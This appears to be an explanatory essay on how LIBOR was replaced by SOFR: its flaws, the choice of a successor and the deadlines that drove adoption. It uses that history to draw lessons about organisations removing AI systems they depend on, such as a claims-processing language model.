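# What the Replacement of LIBOR Shows About Removing AI Systems That Others Depend On

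## What LIBOR was and what it means to depend on an AI system

The London Interbank Offered Rate, or LIBOR, was a set of interest rates published in London every working day. Each rate was an estimate of what a large bank would pay to borrow from another bank, in a given currency and for a given period, without pledging collateral. LIBOR emerged in the late 1960s to serve the market in syndicated loans, which several banks make together, and the British Bankers' Association took charge of it in 1986 (Schrimpf and Sushko, *Beyond LIBOR*, 2019). By the time it came under suspicion, contracts with a face value of hundreds of trillions of dollars relied on it. Regulators first tried to repair it. They and the banks later replaced it, after what the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national regulators, called a decade of preparation (FSB, 2023).

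Companies and public bodies now build their work around AI systems, and some will have to remove one, perhaps because the supplier withdraws it or a government decides it is unsafe. The replacement of LIBOR is a completed example of removing something that a great many others relied on.

### Benchmarks, loans and swaps

A benchmark is a published number that the parties to a contract use to work out what one owes the other. If a company has a floating-rate loan of $10 million at three-month LIBOR plus two percentage points, the lender looks up LIBOR every three months, adds two points and charges interest at that rate. When LIBOR is 3%, the company pays 5% a year, or $125,000 for the quarter. When LIBOR is 4%, it pays $150,000. This suits the bank because its own borrowing costs also move, and the benchmark passes those changes on to the customer. *LIBOR Discontinuation and the Cost of Bank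 Loans* (Kim, Wang and Wu, 2024) cites an estimate that over 97% of syndicated loans used LIBOR.

If the company dislikes the uncertainty, it can sign an interest rate swap, a contract in which two parties exchange interest payments on a sum that neither of them hands over. Suppose the company promises a dealer a fixed 3.2% a year on $10 million, and the dealer promises the company LIBOR on the same amount. When LIBOR is 4%, the dealer owes the company the difference, $20,000 for the quarter, and the company's total bill is $130,000. When LIBOR falls to 3%, the company pays the dealer $5,000 and the total is still $130,000. The total stays fixed only while the loan and the swap use the same benchmark. If someone changes the benchmark in only one contract, the company again carries a risk it had paid to get rid of.

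### How banks made LIBOR, and why it failed

The fullest account of how LIBOR was set is in HM Treasury's *The Wheatley Review of LIBOR* (2012), an inquiry that the British government ordered from Martin Wheatley, a senior financial regulator. At that time LIBOR covered ten currencies and fifteen maturities, or 150 separate rates a day. Each currency had a panel of six to eighteen banks. Every bank on the panel submitted the rate at which it could hypothetically borrow a reasonable amount from other banks just before 11 a.m. Thomson Reuters discarded the highest and lowest submissions and averaged the rest. It discarded more rates from larger panels, four at each end according to Schrimpf and Sushko.

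Dropping the highest and lowest submissions only partly protected the average against a single extreme one. Suppose six banks would submit 3.00, 3.01, 3.02, 3.03, 3.04 and 3.05%. Without the top and bottom figures, the average is 3.025%. If the bank at 3.04% submits 2.95% instead, the calculation discards that false figure, but 3.00% now counts in place of 3.04%, and the average drops to 3.015%. That hundredth of a percentage point is worth $250 a quarter on a $10 million loan and $2.5 million a quarter on swaps with a face value of $100 billion.

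The procedure did not require a bank to have borrowed anything that day. This mattered more as the kind of borrowing that LIBOR described grew rarer. After the 2008 financial crisis, banks became warier of lending to one another without collateral, new liquidity rules made such loans less attractive, and central banks supplied plenty of cash. The US Federal Reserve convened the Alternative Reference Rates Committee (ARRC) to plan the move away from dollar LIBOR. ARRC's *Second Report* (2018) found that in late 2016 and the first half of 2017, the thirty banks that regulators consider most important to the global financial system together borrowed less than $1 billion in three-month loans of this kind on the median day. Only about half as many banks submitted rates for dollar LIBOR, so the committee estimated that the actual borrowing behind the rate was about half that amount.

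Panel banks therefore had to rely on judgement, and they had two reasons to distort their submissions. The association published each submission under the bank's name, so in a crisis a bank that submitted a high figure could appear to be admitting that other banks distrusted it. The panel banks also held loans and derivatives whose value rose or fell with LIBOR, so their traders had an interest in how high or low the rate was.

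Both motives led to misconduct. In June 2012 the UK's Financial Services Authority fined Barclays £59.5 million, and US authorities fined it a further $360 million, over its submissions to LIBOR and to a similar euro rate. The bank's derivatives traders had asked for figures that would help their positions, and managers who worried about bad press had told staff to submit lower ones. Barclays had no specific controls on the process until December 2009. Other banks were fined later, and *Britain calls formal end to Libor in December* (Jones, 2021) puts the fines on lenders in the billions of dollars.

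In his review for HM Treasury, Wheatley nevertheless advised the government to repair LIBOR and keep it. He concluded that replacing it would bring an "unacceptably high risk of significant financial instability" and many lawsuits between parties whose contracts used it. Most firms that responded to the review agreed, and use of the rate had not noticeably fallen since the scandal broke.

### How much depended on it

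Published estimates of total exposure to LIBOR run from about $200 trillion to $800 trillion, partly because some count only dollar LIBOR and others count all currencies. ARRC put dollar LIBOR at $199 trillion at the end of 2016, roughly ten times the annual output of the United States. *Derivatives need alternative if LIBOR fails* (Leong, 2018) gave roughly $350 trillion for all currencies, and Schrimpf and Sushko gave about $400 trillion for the middle of 2018. The estimates also vary with the date, and ARRC's dollar figure had grown to $223 trillion by March 2021, according to ABA Banking Journal's *ARRC* (2021).

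The rest comes from differences in method, since nobody kept a register of contracts. HM Treasury's review arrived at about $300 trillion partly by assuming that half of the contracts in the relevant markets used LIBOR. In January 2021 a director at the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK regulator that by then supervised LIBOR, gave a figure of $260 trillion for all currencies (Schooling Latter, 2021). The American committee's figure for dollars alone was $223 trillion, which would leave less than $40 trillion for sterling, yen, Swiss francs and euros together. Those currencies had made up about two-fifths of the total in the 2012 review's data on swaps and floating-rate bonds. The two bodies probably counted differently, and the drop from $400 trillion to $260 trillion should not be taken as a measure of progress.

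All of these totals consist mostly of notional value, the sum on which the parties calculate their payments. In the swap above, the notional value was $10 million, but the largest payment was $20,000. *OTC derivatives statistics at end-June 2019* (2019), from the Bank for International Settlements, shows the gap across the whole market in privately negotiated derivatives, including many that had nothing to do with LIBOR. Their notional value was $640 trillion. Their gross market value, a better measure of the money at risk, was $12.1 trillion, or $2.7 trillion after allowing for debts that the same two parties could legally set against each other.

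The large figures still matter. ARRC pointed out that most derivatives had no workable rule for what to pay if LIBOR suddenly stopped, so firms could not have counted on offsetting their debts against each other and would not have known what their positions were worth. About 5% of the dollar total, some $8 trillion, was in loans, mortgages, bonds and securities backed by such debts, where the face value is money that somebody has lent. Schooling Latter (2021) estimated in *So long LIBOR* that around 200,000 mortgages in Britain still used LIBOR in 2021.

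LIBOR was used well beyond lending. An inventory that ARRC (2023) reprinted in its closing report includes student loans, commercial leases, penalties for late payment and the valuation of property. No one had planned this. Lenders chose LIBOR because other contracts already used it, which made it easy to hedge, and each new contract gave the next lender the same reason. The committee described this widespread use as the result of many separate decisions over many years, but undoing it took a joint effort.

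The main steps of that effort appear below. The dates come mainly from the committee's closing report and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). A "setting" is LIBOR for one currency and one maturity; 35 remained by 2021.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2012 | The Wheatley Review recommends repairing LIBOR |
| 2013 | The G20 governments ask the Financial Stability Board to review major benchmarks |
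| November 2014 | The Federal Reserve convenes ARRC |
| June 2017 | ARRC picks SOFR, a rate computed from actual overnight loans backed by US Treasury securities, to succeed dollar LIBOR |
| July 2017 | The FCA warns that it cannot guarantee LIBOR after 2021 |
| October 2020 | ISDA, the trade body that writes standard terms for derivatives, releases a protocol for adding replacement rates to existing contracts |
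| March 2021 | The FCA and LIBOR's administrator announce end dates for every panel |
| 31 December 2021 | 24 settings stop; six in sterling and yen continue as "synthetic" LIBOR, a temporary rate calculated from the successor rates |
| March 2022 | The US Congress passes a law for contracts with no workable replacement term |
| 30 June 2023 | The last panel of banks, for the dollar, closes |
| 30 September 2024 | The last three synthetic dollar settings appear for the final time |

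### Depending on an AI system

An organisation depends on an AI system when its contracts, software or staff cannot function at the usual standard without it. An ordinary office can have all three levels of dependence at once. A car insurer's claims department, for example, might build its work around a large language model, an AI system that reads and produces text. The model would compare each claim with the policy, estimate the repair bill and draft a decision for a clerk to check and sign.

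The insurer may be able to end its contract with the model's supplier easily enough, but its promises to other people are harder to get out of. Suppose it has guaranteed brokers an answer within two days, at a fee per claim that makes sense only if the model does most of the reading. The insurer would still be bound by those promises after removing the model.

In the software, engineers have worded instructions to suit this particular model, written a payment program that requires answers in a fixed layout, and based tests on the errors this model tends to make. A different model may follow the same instructions differently, and the payment program might then stop or, worse, pay the wrong sums.

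People and institutions are the third level. The experienced assessors have retired or moved on. Newer clerks have checked thousands of drafts but have never worked out a claim from scratch. The old training course has lapsed, and managers no longer know how many people the department would need to do the work by hand.

Being free to leave at one level does little to reduce dependence at the others. A generous exit clause, for example, will not bring back an assessor who has retired. Dependence on LIBOR was mostly in contracts, but also to a large extent in software, because banks had built the rate into their trading and risk management systems. It seems to have had little effect on human skill. Staff had to learn new conventions, but loan officers had never stopped judging borrowers themselves, so we can learn little from LIBOR about lost expertise.

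"Removing AI" can also mean four different acts, some much harder than others. The easiest is changing the version, as when the claims department moves to the supplier's next release of the same model. Often the department has no choice, because suppliers withdraw old models on announced dates. LIBOR changed in a similar way after the Wheatley Review, when a new administrator took over and tightened the rules for submissions while contracts kept using the old name.

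An organisation can also restrict what a model is used for. The insurer might let the model draft letters but not propose payments, or let it finish open claims but take no new ones. US regulators took the second approach with dollar LIBOR. They told banks to stop using it in new contracts after 2021 but let existing contracts use it until mid-2023.

Substitution means replacing an AI system with another that does the same job, such as a rival supplier's model. Full removal means returning the work to people or to software without AI. For the claims department, substitution is mainly a problem of contracts and software, while full removal needs the assessors to do the work.

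LIBOR was replaced with another benchmark. The company in the example still has a floating-rate loan, and its lender still adds a margin to a published rate, but the published rate is a different one. The equivalent of removing an AI system without replacing it would have been to give up benchmarks and lend at fixed rates, which nobody proposed. Some old bonds would have become fixed-rate by accident, because their terms froze the interest rate at LIBOR's last published value, and the planners worked to prevent this. The question is which of the conditions that made the substitution possible also hold for AI systems, and whether any of them would help an organisation that had to remove a system within days or had nothing to replace it with.

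## How a successor was chosen and kept from repeating the fault

When the Federal Reserve convened ARRC in November 2014, it asked the committee to find a dollar rate based on far more actual trading than LIBOR. The first members were fifteen large derivatives dealers. The Fed also wanted better contract terms and a timetable with measures of success, but ARRC was to encourage voluntary adoption rather than plan a compulsory switch. The committee was in effect preparing a backup, since nobody had yet decided that LIBOR would end and the FSB had recommended that regulators strengthen it while developing alternatives.

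The new rate also had to be "risk-free (or nearly risk-free)", with little or no allowance for the chance that a borrowing bank might fail. Lenders would later reopen the question of whether to include such an allowance. ARRC's *Interim Report and Consultation* (2016) justifies the requirement on the grounds that much of LIBOR's use did not come from an inherent need for a rate that tracked banks' own borrowing costs. A pension fund protecting itself against a general rise in interest rates, for example, has no particular reason to want a measure of how far banks trust each other.

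### The criteria and the candidates

ARRC drew its criteria largely from principles that the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), an association of national market regulators, had published in 2013. The most important was the quality of the underlying market. Members looked at how much trading took place each day and whether it would continue in a crisis or after a change in regulation. They also wanted clear rules about which trades counted, published data, accountable governance and some prospect that people would trade contracts tied to the rate. The Fed added the condition that the choice should not restrict how it ran monetary policy.

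ARRC made its own assessment of compliance with the IOSCO principles rather than accept anyone's certificate. It did so even for LIBOR, whose administrator had attested that the rate met the principles.

The main candidates appear below, with the committee's figures for average daily trading in 2017.

| Candidate | Daily trading | ARRC's main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Three-month bank borrowing without collateral, as in LIBOR | About $0.5 billion | Too few trades, and fewer in a crisis |
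| Three-month Treasury bills | About $13 billion | Poor match for private borrowing costs |
| Federal funds rate (overnight loans between banks and a few other institutions) | $79 billion | Few lenders, and a possible constraint on the Fed |
| Overnight bank funding rate (a wider set of overnight loans without collateral) | $197 billion | Runner-up, with less resilient trading |
| Overnight loans backed by Treasury securities | $754 billion | Chosen, as SOFR |
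| Rates set by the Fed itself | None needed | The Fed might change or abolish them |
| Fixed rates in swaps tied to the federal funds rate | Few trades at any one maturity | Not enough for a daily rate |

A rate built from banks' actual borrowing for a month or longer would have been the closest match to LIBOR, but like LIBOR it would have rested on too few transactions. In November and December 2008, the Fed had enough data on only 10 of 40 trading days to publish its three-month rate for commercial paper, a kind of short-term IOU, issued by highly rated financial companies. The set of borrowers also kept changing, so the rate could move just because a weaker bank had borrowed that day. Treasury bills had plenty of trading, but investors buy them for safety in a crisis, so their yields tend to fall when private borrowers' costs rise.

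That left two overnight rates. The loans behind the overnight bank funding rate had seemed plentiful in 2016, at over $300 billion a day, but the daily average for the first half of 2017 was about a third lower. New rules for money market funds had removed some of the lending. Most of what remained came from a small group of institutions that could not earn interest on deposits at the Fed and lent to banks that could. This lending would shrink if the gap narrowed between the rate banks paid on the loans and the rate they earned at the Fed.

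The other finalist was a rate from the market in repurchase agreements, or repos. In a repo, one firm sells Treasury securities to another and agrees to buy them back, often the next day, for slightly more. This is in effect a secured loan, and the difference in price is the interest. Many kinds of firm borrow and lend this way, and a clear majority of the end users who advised ARRC preferred the repo rate. In June 2017 ARRC's members unanimously chose SOFR, which the Federal Reserve Bank of New York computes from three parts of the repo market. The volume of trading behind SOFR was roughly 1,500 times what the committee estimated for three-month LIBOR. Groups in Britain, Japan and Switzerland also chose overnight rates, after each concluded that no sound rate for longer periods was available.

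### What SOFR leaves out

LIBOR rose when lenders began to doubt banks, but SOFR mostly does not, because a repo lender holds Treasury securities it can sell if the borrower fails.

SOFR also covers only one night. Three-month LIBOR came out at the start of the quarter, so a company knew on the first day what it would owe on the last. A loan that uses overnight SOFR has to combine about ninety daily rates, and the final figure is known only when the quarter is nearly over. Leaving aside the treatment of weekends, the compound rate for a period of N days is:

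rate = (360 / N) × [(1 + r₁/360) × (1 + r₂/360) × … × (1 + r_N/360) − 1]

Here r₁ is SOFR on the first day, r₂ on the second, and so on. If SOFR is 3% for the first 45 days and 4% for the next 45, the compound rate is about 3.515%, and the company with a $10 million loan at two points over the benchmark owes roughly $137,900 in interest for the quarter. It could only have guessed that amount on the first day. An advantage of averaging is that a jump of three points on a single day adds only about 0.03 points to the quarter's rate. In data from 2014 to 2017, ARRC found that a three-month average of SOFR varied less than three-month LIBOR did.

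Derivatives traders already used contracts tied to overnight rates and could adapt fairly easily. Many corporate borrowers found it harder, and ARRC promised to work on a rate that borrowers could know in advance.

### The lenders' objection

The more serious complaint was that SOFR does not reflect banks' credit risk. Suppose a bank pays 3.2% for its own funds and lends at SOFR plus 2.2 points. With SOFR at 3%, the loan brings in 5.2% and the bank keeps two points. In a crisis, the bank's cost of funds might rise to 4% while SOFR falls to 2% because investors crowd into Treasury securities. The loan then brings in 4.2%, leaving the bank 0.2 points. Under LIBOR, the loan rate would probably have risen along with the bank's costs. The spread adjustment later added to old contracts could not solve this because it was fixed.

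Credit lines make the problem worse. A company that has arranged in advance to borrow at SOFR plus a fixed margin has a strong incentive to draw the money in a crisis, when other lenders charge more and the bank can least afford to lend.

As early as 2017, someone pointed out to ARRC in a written question that SOFR would probably lower loan rates but would not lower banks' funding costs. *Credit-sensitive Libor replacements still seek traction* (Hintze, 2025) describes a letter that eight large regional banks sent to regulators in September 2019. The banks supported SOFR but warned that it could make them less willing to lend in times of stress. Hintze also cites research in the *Journal of Finance*, co-written by Darrell Duffie of Stanford, that supports the banks. It found that banks offer credit lines more readily when the benchmark rises with their own costs, because customers then have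 less incentive to draw on the lines at the worst moment.

The authorities did not really dispute the mismatch. They answered that the markets in which banks borrow without collateral were too thin to support a widely used benchmark, and the FSB believed that a new rate based on them would bring back LIBOR's weaknesses. Still, US bank regulators said they would not criticise a bank solely for using another rate in its business loans, provided it understood how the rate was made and where it was fragile.

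For derivatives this seems a good answer, since they mostly hedged interest rates in general. It helped much less for a regional bank with a large book of credit lines. In 2025 the treasurer of one of the eight banks told Hintze that the concerns remained and that the bank had no good way to deal with them. But a credit-sensitive rate would only have passed the cost on to borrowers in the middle of a crisis.

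### Attempts to rebuild LIBOR

Several firms tried to supply what SOFR lacked. Bloomberg created the Bloomberg Short-Term Bank Yield Index (BSBY), which had a credit component and was known in advance. The American Financial Exchange, a lending market for smaller banks, based Ameribor on loans its members made to each other without collateral and on other data about unsecured borrowing.

Bloomberg (2021) announced in April 2021 that a global accounting firm had confirmed that its credit-sensitive rate, BSBY, adhered to the IOSCO principles. Five months later, IOSCO's *Statement on Credit Sensitive Rates* (2021) warned administrators that showing compliance once was not enough. IOSCO then conducted its own review of two credit-sensitive rates and two versions of Term SOFR, the forward-looking rate derived from SOFR futures, using SOFR itself for comparison.

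IOSCO's *Statement on Alternatives to USD Libor* (2023), published three days after the last LIBOR panel closed, concluded that the credit-sensitive rates shared LIBOR's "inverted pyramid" weakness, in which a small amount of trading supports a far larger amount of contracts. The more contracts depend on a few trades, the more someone can gain by distorting those trades. At the end of 2016, there was about $400,000 of dollar LIBOR contracts for every $1 of estimated daily trading behind the three-month rate. If the same contracts had used SOFR, the figure would have been about $260. This comparison is rough because many of the contracts used other maturities.

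IOSCO told the administrators, and the auditors they had hired, to stop describing the reviewed rates as compliant. It did not name the rates, but LSTA, the trade body for the US loan market, identified them as BSBY and Ameribor. According to a digest by the law firm Mayer Brown (2023), Ameribor's operator replied that independent risk and accounting firms had found the rate compliant. IOSCO sent its findings on each rate privately to the administrators, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the criticism applied to Ameribor. Even so, the auditors' approval was clearly weak evidence of compliance, as it had been for LIBOR.

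Bloomberg proposed ending BSBY in September 2023 and published it for the last time on 15 November 2024 (ISDA, *Future Cessation of the Bloomberg Short-Term Bank Yield Index (“BSBY”)*, 2023). Bloomberg's stated reason was that few products used the rate and growth was unlikely (LSTA, 2023). Bank of America had backed BSBY, but The Bond Buyer's *RIP BSBY* describes banks and borrowers as slow to take it up. Regulators' open preference for SOFR must have discouraged some of them. Term SOFR probably hurt BSBY as much, because it also let borrowers know their rate in advance, which had been one of BSBY's main attractions.

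Ameribor is still in use. Intercontinental Exchange (ICE), whose subsidiary had run LIBOR, bought Ameribor's operator, and ICE (2025) says more than 1,000 American banks and financial institutions use the rate. That figure may overstate Ameribor's role in lending, since the regional bank treasurer who spoke to Hintze had offered Ameribor loans and found no customers.

A newer index, AXI, handles the thin market differently, by pooling banks' funding costs on borrowings from overnight to five years so that it doesn't depend on data from any single maturity. Duffie, who helped design it, points out that it rose sharply at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic and again when several regional banks failed in 2023, which is what lenders want from such a rate. Large banks have begun to use it internally, but by mid-2025 it was still little used in lending.

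### The limits on Term SOFR

Term SOFR solves the timing problem but could repeat LIBOR's fault of having many contracts depend on a rate based on little trading. CME Group, the exchange operator that publishes Term SOFR, derives it from trading in contracts tied to overnight SOFR. If traders moved from those contracts into Term SOFR derivatives, they would reduce the trading that CME uses to compute the rate.

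ARRC therefore endorsed Term SOFR in July 2021 for a short list of uses: business loans, old LIBOR loans and bonds that needed a replacement, and securities that hold Term SOFR assets. It said borrowers could buy derivatives to hedge such loans, but dealers should not trade Term SOFR derivatives with each other, with a few narrow exceptions. For new consumer loans and most new bonds, it recommended overnight SOFR or an average of it. The committee intended these limits to be permanent. They began as recommendations, but in April 2023 CME wrote them into its licence agreement, so a firm that ignores them now risks breaking a contract.

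The limits make hedges more expensive for borrowers, because the dealers that sell these hedges accumulate risk they cannot pass to other dealers. ARRC eased the limits slightly in April 2023 so that dealers could pass more of that risk to other kinds of firm.

So far the limits seem to have held. In October 2025, members of the Reference Rate Use Committee (2025), an industry group that the New York Fed set up after ARRC closed, reported that overnight SOFR was in broad use and that Term SOFR was staying within its recommended uses. In May 2026, however, the Reference Rate Use Committee (2026) discussed reported interest in tying Federal Home Loan Bank advances, which are loans from a group of government-sponsored lenders to banks and other members, to Term SOFR. The committee responded by restating the importance of the limits. This evidence is fairly weak because it consists of market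 participants describing their own market without published figures, but it does show that people were still looking for new uses three years after LIBOR's last panel closed.

### Why Europe kept EURIBOR

The euro area kept EURIBOR, its nearest equivalent to LIBOR. EURIBOR measures what banks pay to borrow euros without collateral for up to a year, and many European mortgages use it. In 2016 ARRC listed it alongside LIBOR as a benchmark based on too little trading, a problem that better governance alone could not fix. In 2019 its administrator, the European Money Markets Institute, began requiring banks to base their submissions on their own transactions where possible, and let them use related data and models where they had too few. The Belgian financial regulator authorised the reformed rate that year under EU law.

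LIBOR had been reformed in much the same way, but its panel banks still had to rely on judgement for most submissions. Two banks left the dollar panel after 2016, and the FCA could not legally force the others to stay indefinitely. EURIBOR lost banks too, but enough remained to keep it going. Keeping enough banks was probably the decisive difference, along with European authorities' willingness to accept a rate that still used some estimates.

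A faulty benchmark can therefore sometimes stay in use if repairs reduce the fault and its suppliers are willing to continue. With LIBOR, the repairs did not go far enough and the suppliers wanted to leave. Europe's choice to keep EURIBOR may yet prove riskier, since EURIBOR still depends on a market that can shrink in a crisis. But American supporters of credit-sensitive rates have noticed that choice, and participants at an April 2025 meeting that US regulators attended discussed the fact that Europe and China had kept such rates.

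### Putting SOFR to work before LIBOR ended

SOFR was not yet usable when ARRC chose it, because companies would not borrow at a rate they could not hedge, and dealers had little reason to build a market without customers. ARRC planned for its own members to trade first. The New York Fed began publishing SOFR in April 2018, futures followed in May, and in July the first SOFR swap went through a clearing house, which stands between the two sides of a trade and guarantees payment. In October 2020 the two main clearing houses switched to SOFR for valuing all the dollar swaps they held, on a single day according to ARRC's *Transition from LIBOR*. From then on, firms with such swaps were exposed to SOFR whether or not they had sought to be, which gave them a reason to trade it.

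By the time the dollar panel closed in June 2023, the New York Fed had been publishing SOFR for more than five years. SOFR did not exist when ARRC first met, but the repo market did, so the authorities only had to measure a price that firms were already paying one another. The replacement relied on having a tested successor in use before the old rate ended. For an insurer to meet the same condition, a second AI model would need to have processed real claims while the first was still running, preferably including the rush after a bad storm, and a signed contract with a second supplier would not be enough.

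## Why warnings failed and fixed deadlines worked

Having SOFR ready was not enough to make firms leave LIBOR. Total exposure to dollar LIBOR grew by $24 trillion between the end of 2016 and the end of 2020, according to ARRC's *Progress Report* (2021). Most of the growth was in derivatives, but banks' holdings of business loans tied to LIBOR also grew.

### Warnings without an end date

The US Financial Stability Oversight Council, which brings together the country's main financial regulators, warned in 2013 that too few transactions supported LIBOR and that better governance could not fix this. In 2014 it added that banks might not be able to keep producing the rate, and that its end could cause substantial disruption. ARRC reprinted both warnings in its closing report and concluded that most firms did not take them seriously until the summer of 2017.

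The firms had some excuse. According to *Leaving LIBOR* (Romero, 2018), several panel banks announced in 2013 that they planned to leave, but the UK regulator sent them letters hinting that leaving would harm their relationship with it. Regulators kept persuading banks to stay for years and said little about it publicly. LIBOR still came out every working day, so most users saw little sign of trouble.

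Andrew Bailey, then chief executive of the FCA, made the problem public in a speech on 27 July, *The future of LIBOR* (2017). For one currency and maturity, he said, around a dozen panel banks had together made just fifteen transactions of a suitable size in 2016. He did not think it right to make banks submit estimates indefinitely. When he asked the panel banks and other regulators how long an orderly replacement would take, most thought four or five years would be difficult but probably enough, and anything shorter would be too little. The FCA could not force a bank to stay on the panels for that long, so he asked all twenty banks to stay voluntarily until the end of 2021. After that, the FCA would no longer persuade or compel them to stay.

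Bailey said in the speech that the administrator, ICE Benchmark Administration (IBA), and the banks could keep producing LIBOR after 2021 if they wished, but that nobody should count on it. Many accounts, including that of Kim and colleagues, treat the speech as an announcement that LIBOR would end, which is more than he said. The speech did change how firms saw SOFR. ARRC says most firms had probably regarded it as a precaution before, and many now expected to need it.

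Their new contracts changed much less. Kim and colleagues found that over 80% of the loans they studied from 2015 to 2017 used LIBOR, and still more than 77% in 2018 and 2019. They also report that *The Economist* had counted only seven or eight bonds sold with SOFR as the benchmark by 27 September 2018, fourteen months after the speech.

That last figure makes the response look worse than it was, because SOFR was less than six months old. Bloomberg's *America's Libor Alternative Is Gaining Traction on Wall Street*, from about the same time, describes the project as ahead of ARRC's schedule, though trading in SOFR derivatives was still thin.

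The figures from early 2021 are harder to excuse because SOFR was nearly three years old by then. At longer maturities, the value of outstanding SOFR swaps was only 1–2% that of LIBOR swaps. ARRC had also surveyed its working group of about 90 companies that borrow from banks. Roughly two-thirds of respondents said their banks offered them no alternative to LIBOR, and the same proportion said their banks were not even discussing one.

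### Why no one wanted to go first

When the FCA asked firms why they used LIBOR, they most often said that others used it, that the alternatives were less established, and that contracts tied to those alternatives were harder to trade. Duffie and the economist Jeremy Stein, whom Romero quotes, called this a coordination problem. Each firm may prefer that everyone switch but still have good reason not to switch alone.

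An illustration with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose every firm uses either an old rate or a new one. A firm gains 10 times the share of firms that use the same rate as it does, because a popular rate is easier to trade and hedge. The new rate is also better designed, which is worth an extra 2 to anyone who uses it. If x is the share of firms on the new rate, then:

gain from the new rate = 10x + 2

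gain from the old rate = 10 × (1 − x)

The first is larger than the second only when x is greater than 0.4, so a firm benefits from moving only once more than 40% of firms have moved.

| Share of firms on the new rate | Gain from the new rate | Gain from the old rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 | 10 |
| 20% | 4 | 8 |
| 40% | 6 | 6 |
| 60% | 8 | 4 |
| 100% | 12 | 0 |

If everyone moves, each firm ends up with 12 instead of 10. But the first firm to move gives up 10 and gets about 2. Telling firms that the new rate is better will not help, since they may already agree. The new rate would attract the first firm by quality alone only if its extra gain were more than 10.

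A vague warning doesn't do much better. Suppose a firm thinks there is a 25% chance that the old rate will end during the life of its next contract. If it does end, everyone will be on the new rate and a contract on the old one will be worth nothing. Staying on the old rate gives the firm 10 if that rate continues, or 7.5 on average. Moving at once gives it 2 if the old rate continues and 12 if it ends, or 4.5 on average, so the firm stays. With these numbers, it would move first only if it thought the chance of the old rate ending was above 40%.

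Regulators could therefore break the deadlock by making the end of the old rate close to certain, or by getting a large enough group to switch on the same day. The real market was more complicated, because a few dealers did much of the trading and switching had its own costs. Firms could also wait. The economist David Skeie told Romero in 2018 that the real uncertainty was still a few years off, so it was "a lot easier to not go first".

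Bailey gave the example of TOIS, a Swiss reference rate. Swiss firms had known for some time that it would not survive, but they began serious work on replacing it only after there was an agreed end date of 29 December 2017.

### How the deadlines took hold

No single series tracks adoption through the whole period. Kim and colleagues' figures cover loans. For swaps, Eris Futures' *SOFR First propels SOFR to 20% market share* (2021) cites trading data from the firm Clarus for the summer of 2021, and ARRC's *Year-End Progress Report* (2021) extends the record to November. A broader indicator, produced jointly by ISDA and Clarus, covers futures, which are standard contracts traded on exchanges, as well as swaps that go through clearing houses. The figures below come from the indicator's reports for December 2021, March 2023 and the end of 2023.

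The shares of derivatives trading are based on risk, meaning how much the contracts' value changes when interest rates move by a hundredth of a percentage point. This prevents a huge volume of very short contracts from dominating the shares. The 1–2% figure for March 2021 instead compares the amounts of SOFR and LIBOR swaps outstanding.

| Step | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Panel banks' agreement to stay until the end of 2021 (November 2017) | LIBOR in over 80% of loans, 2015–17 | LIBOR in over 77% of loans, 2018–19 |
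| Announcement of end dates (March 2021) | SOFR swaps outstanding worth 1–2% of LIBOR swaps at longer maturities | SOFR 3% of swap risk traded, late May to late July 2021 |
| Dealers' common switching date (26 July 2021) | 3% of swap risk traded | Over 20% in the first week, roughly 40% by November |
| US regulators' deadline for new use (31 December 2021) | SOFR 25.3% of risk traded in all dollar rate derivatives, December 2021 | 59.9%, last quarter of 2022 |
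| Conversion of dollar contracts by clearing houses (second quarter of 2023) | 61.5%, March 2023 | 72.3%, last quarter of 2023 |

In November 2017 the FCA confirmed that all twenty panel banks had agreed to keep submitting rates for LIBOR until the end of 2021. This dealt with a second coordination problem, among the banks themselves. Bailey had feared that if one bank left, others would want to follow, until too few remained to calculate LIBOR. The agreement gave everyone time to prepare, but it probably also encouraged delay, since users now had good reason to expect four more years of LIBOR.

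In the Federal Reserve's *Statement on LIBOR Transition* (30 November 2020), three US bank regulators encouraged banks to stop signing new LIBOR contracts as soon as practicable and by the end of 2021 at the latest. But they also said that new contracts after that date would create "safety and soundness risks" and that they would examine banks accordingly. Federal law requires banks to operate safely and soundly, so a bank that kept signing them risked action by its supervisor.

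The regulators allowed some exceptions. For example, a bank could still sign a LIBOR contract in 2022 to reduce the risk from an older one, or to help a client exit an existing position. Without these exceptions, the deadline could have stopped firms from getting rid of risks they already had.

The Federal Reserve later told its examiners how to check banks' progress in moving off LIBOR. If a bank was lagging, examiners were to plan extra targeted reviews before the end of 2021 or ask the bank's main supervisor to do so, according to Mondaq's *US FRB Issues Examiner Guidance for Assessing LIBOR Transition Progress*.

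The pressure worked slowly at first. In March 2021 most US banks still offered LIBOR as their main or only floating rate for business loans. Several associations of corporate borrowers then wrote to the regulators to complain about the pace and ask for loans based on SOFR.

Mortgages moved off LIBOR faster because two large buyers required it. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, government-sponsored companies that buy home loans from lenders, stopped accepting adjustable-rate mortgages tied to LIBOR at the end of 2020. A lender that wanted to sell them adjustable-rate mortgages then had to use another benchmark, regardless of its examiner's view.

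On 5 March 2021, after most of the panel banks had given notice that they would leave, IBA announced when it would stop publishing each LIBOR setting based on banks' submissions. The FCA confirmed that all 35 settings would either stop or cease to represent the market they were meant to measure. Its announcement also fixed the spread adjustments in many contracts that already had replacement terms.

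Dealers now knew when LIBOR would end, and nobody could reasonably hope that it would survive in its old form. Yet SOFR accounted for only 3% of swap risk traded in the sixty days to 25 July. The main dollar settings had more than two years left, and dealers had no common date for leaving LIBOR. A dealer that quoted SOFR while its rivals quoted LIBOR would still have found fewer firms to trade with.

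**"SOFR First".** On 8 June, the benchmarks subcommittee of an advisory committee to the CFTC (2021), the US derivatives regulator, recommended that dealers switch their trading with each other to SOFR on 26 July. Dealers often trade through specialist brokers, who would then treat a SOFR swap instead of a LIBOR swap as the standard contract. The recommendation applied only to trades between dealers. They could still sell LIBOR swaps to clients who needed them, as the CFTC explained in answers to common questions.

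Rostin Behnam, the CFTC's acting chairman, supported the plan in his *Opening Statement* to the committee in July. He had argued that it would be "indefensible" for a market regulator to do nothing while firms kept using LIBOR out of habit.

SOFR's share of swap risk rose from 3% to over 20% within a week. By December, SOFR swaps made up 80–100% of swap trading between dealers. In later phases of the CFTC plan, dealers moved cross-currency swaps in September and options and similar contracts in November, then adopted principles for exchange-traded products in December. Monthly trading in SOFR swaps and related derivatives had grown by more than 600% since March.

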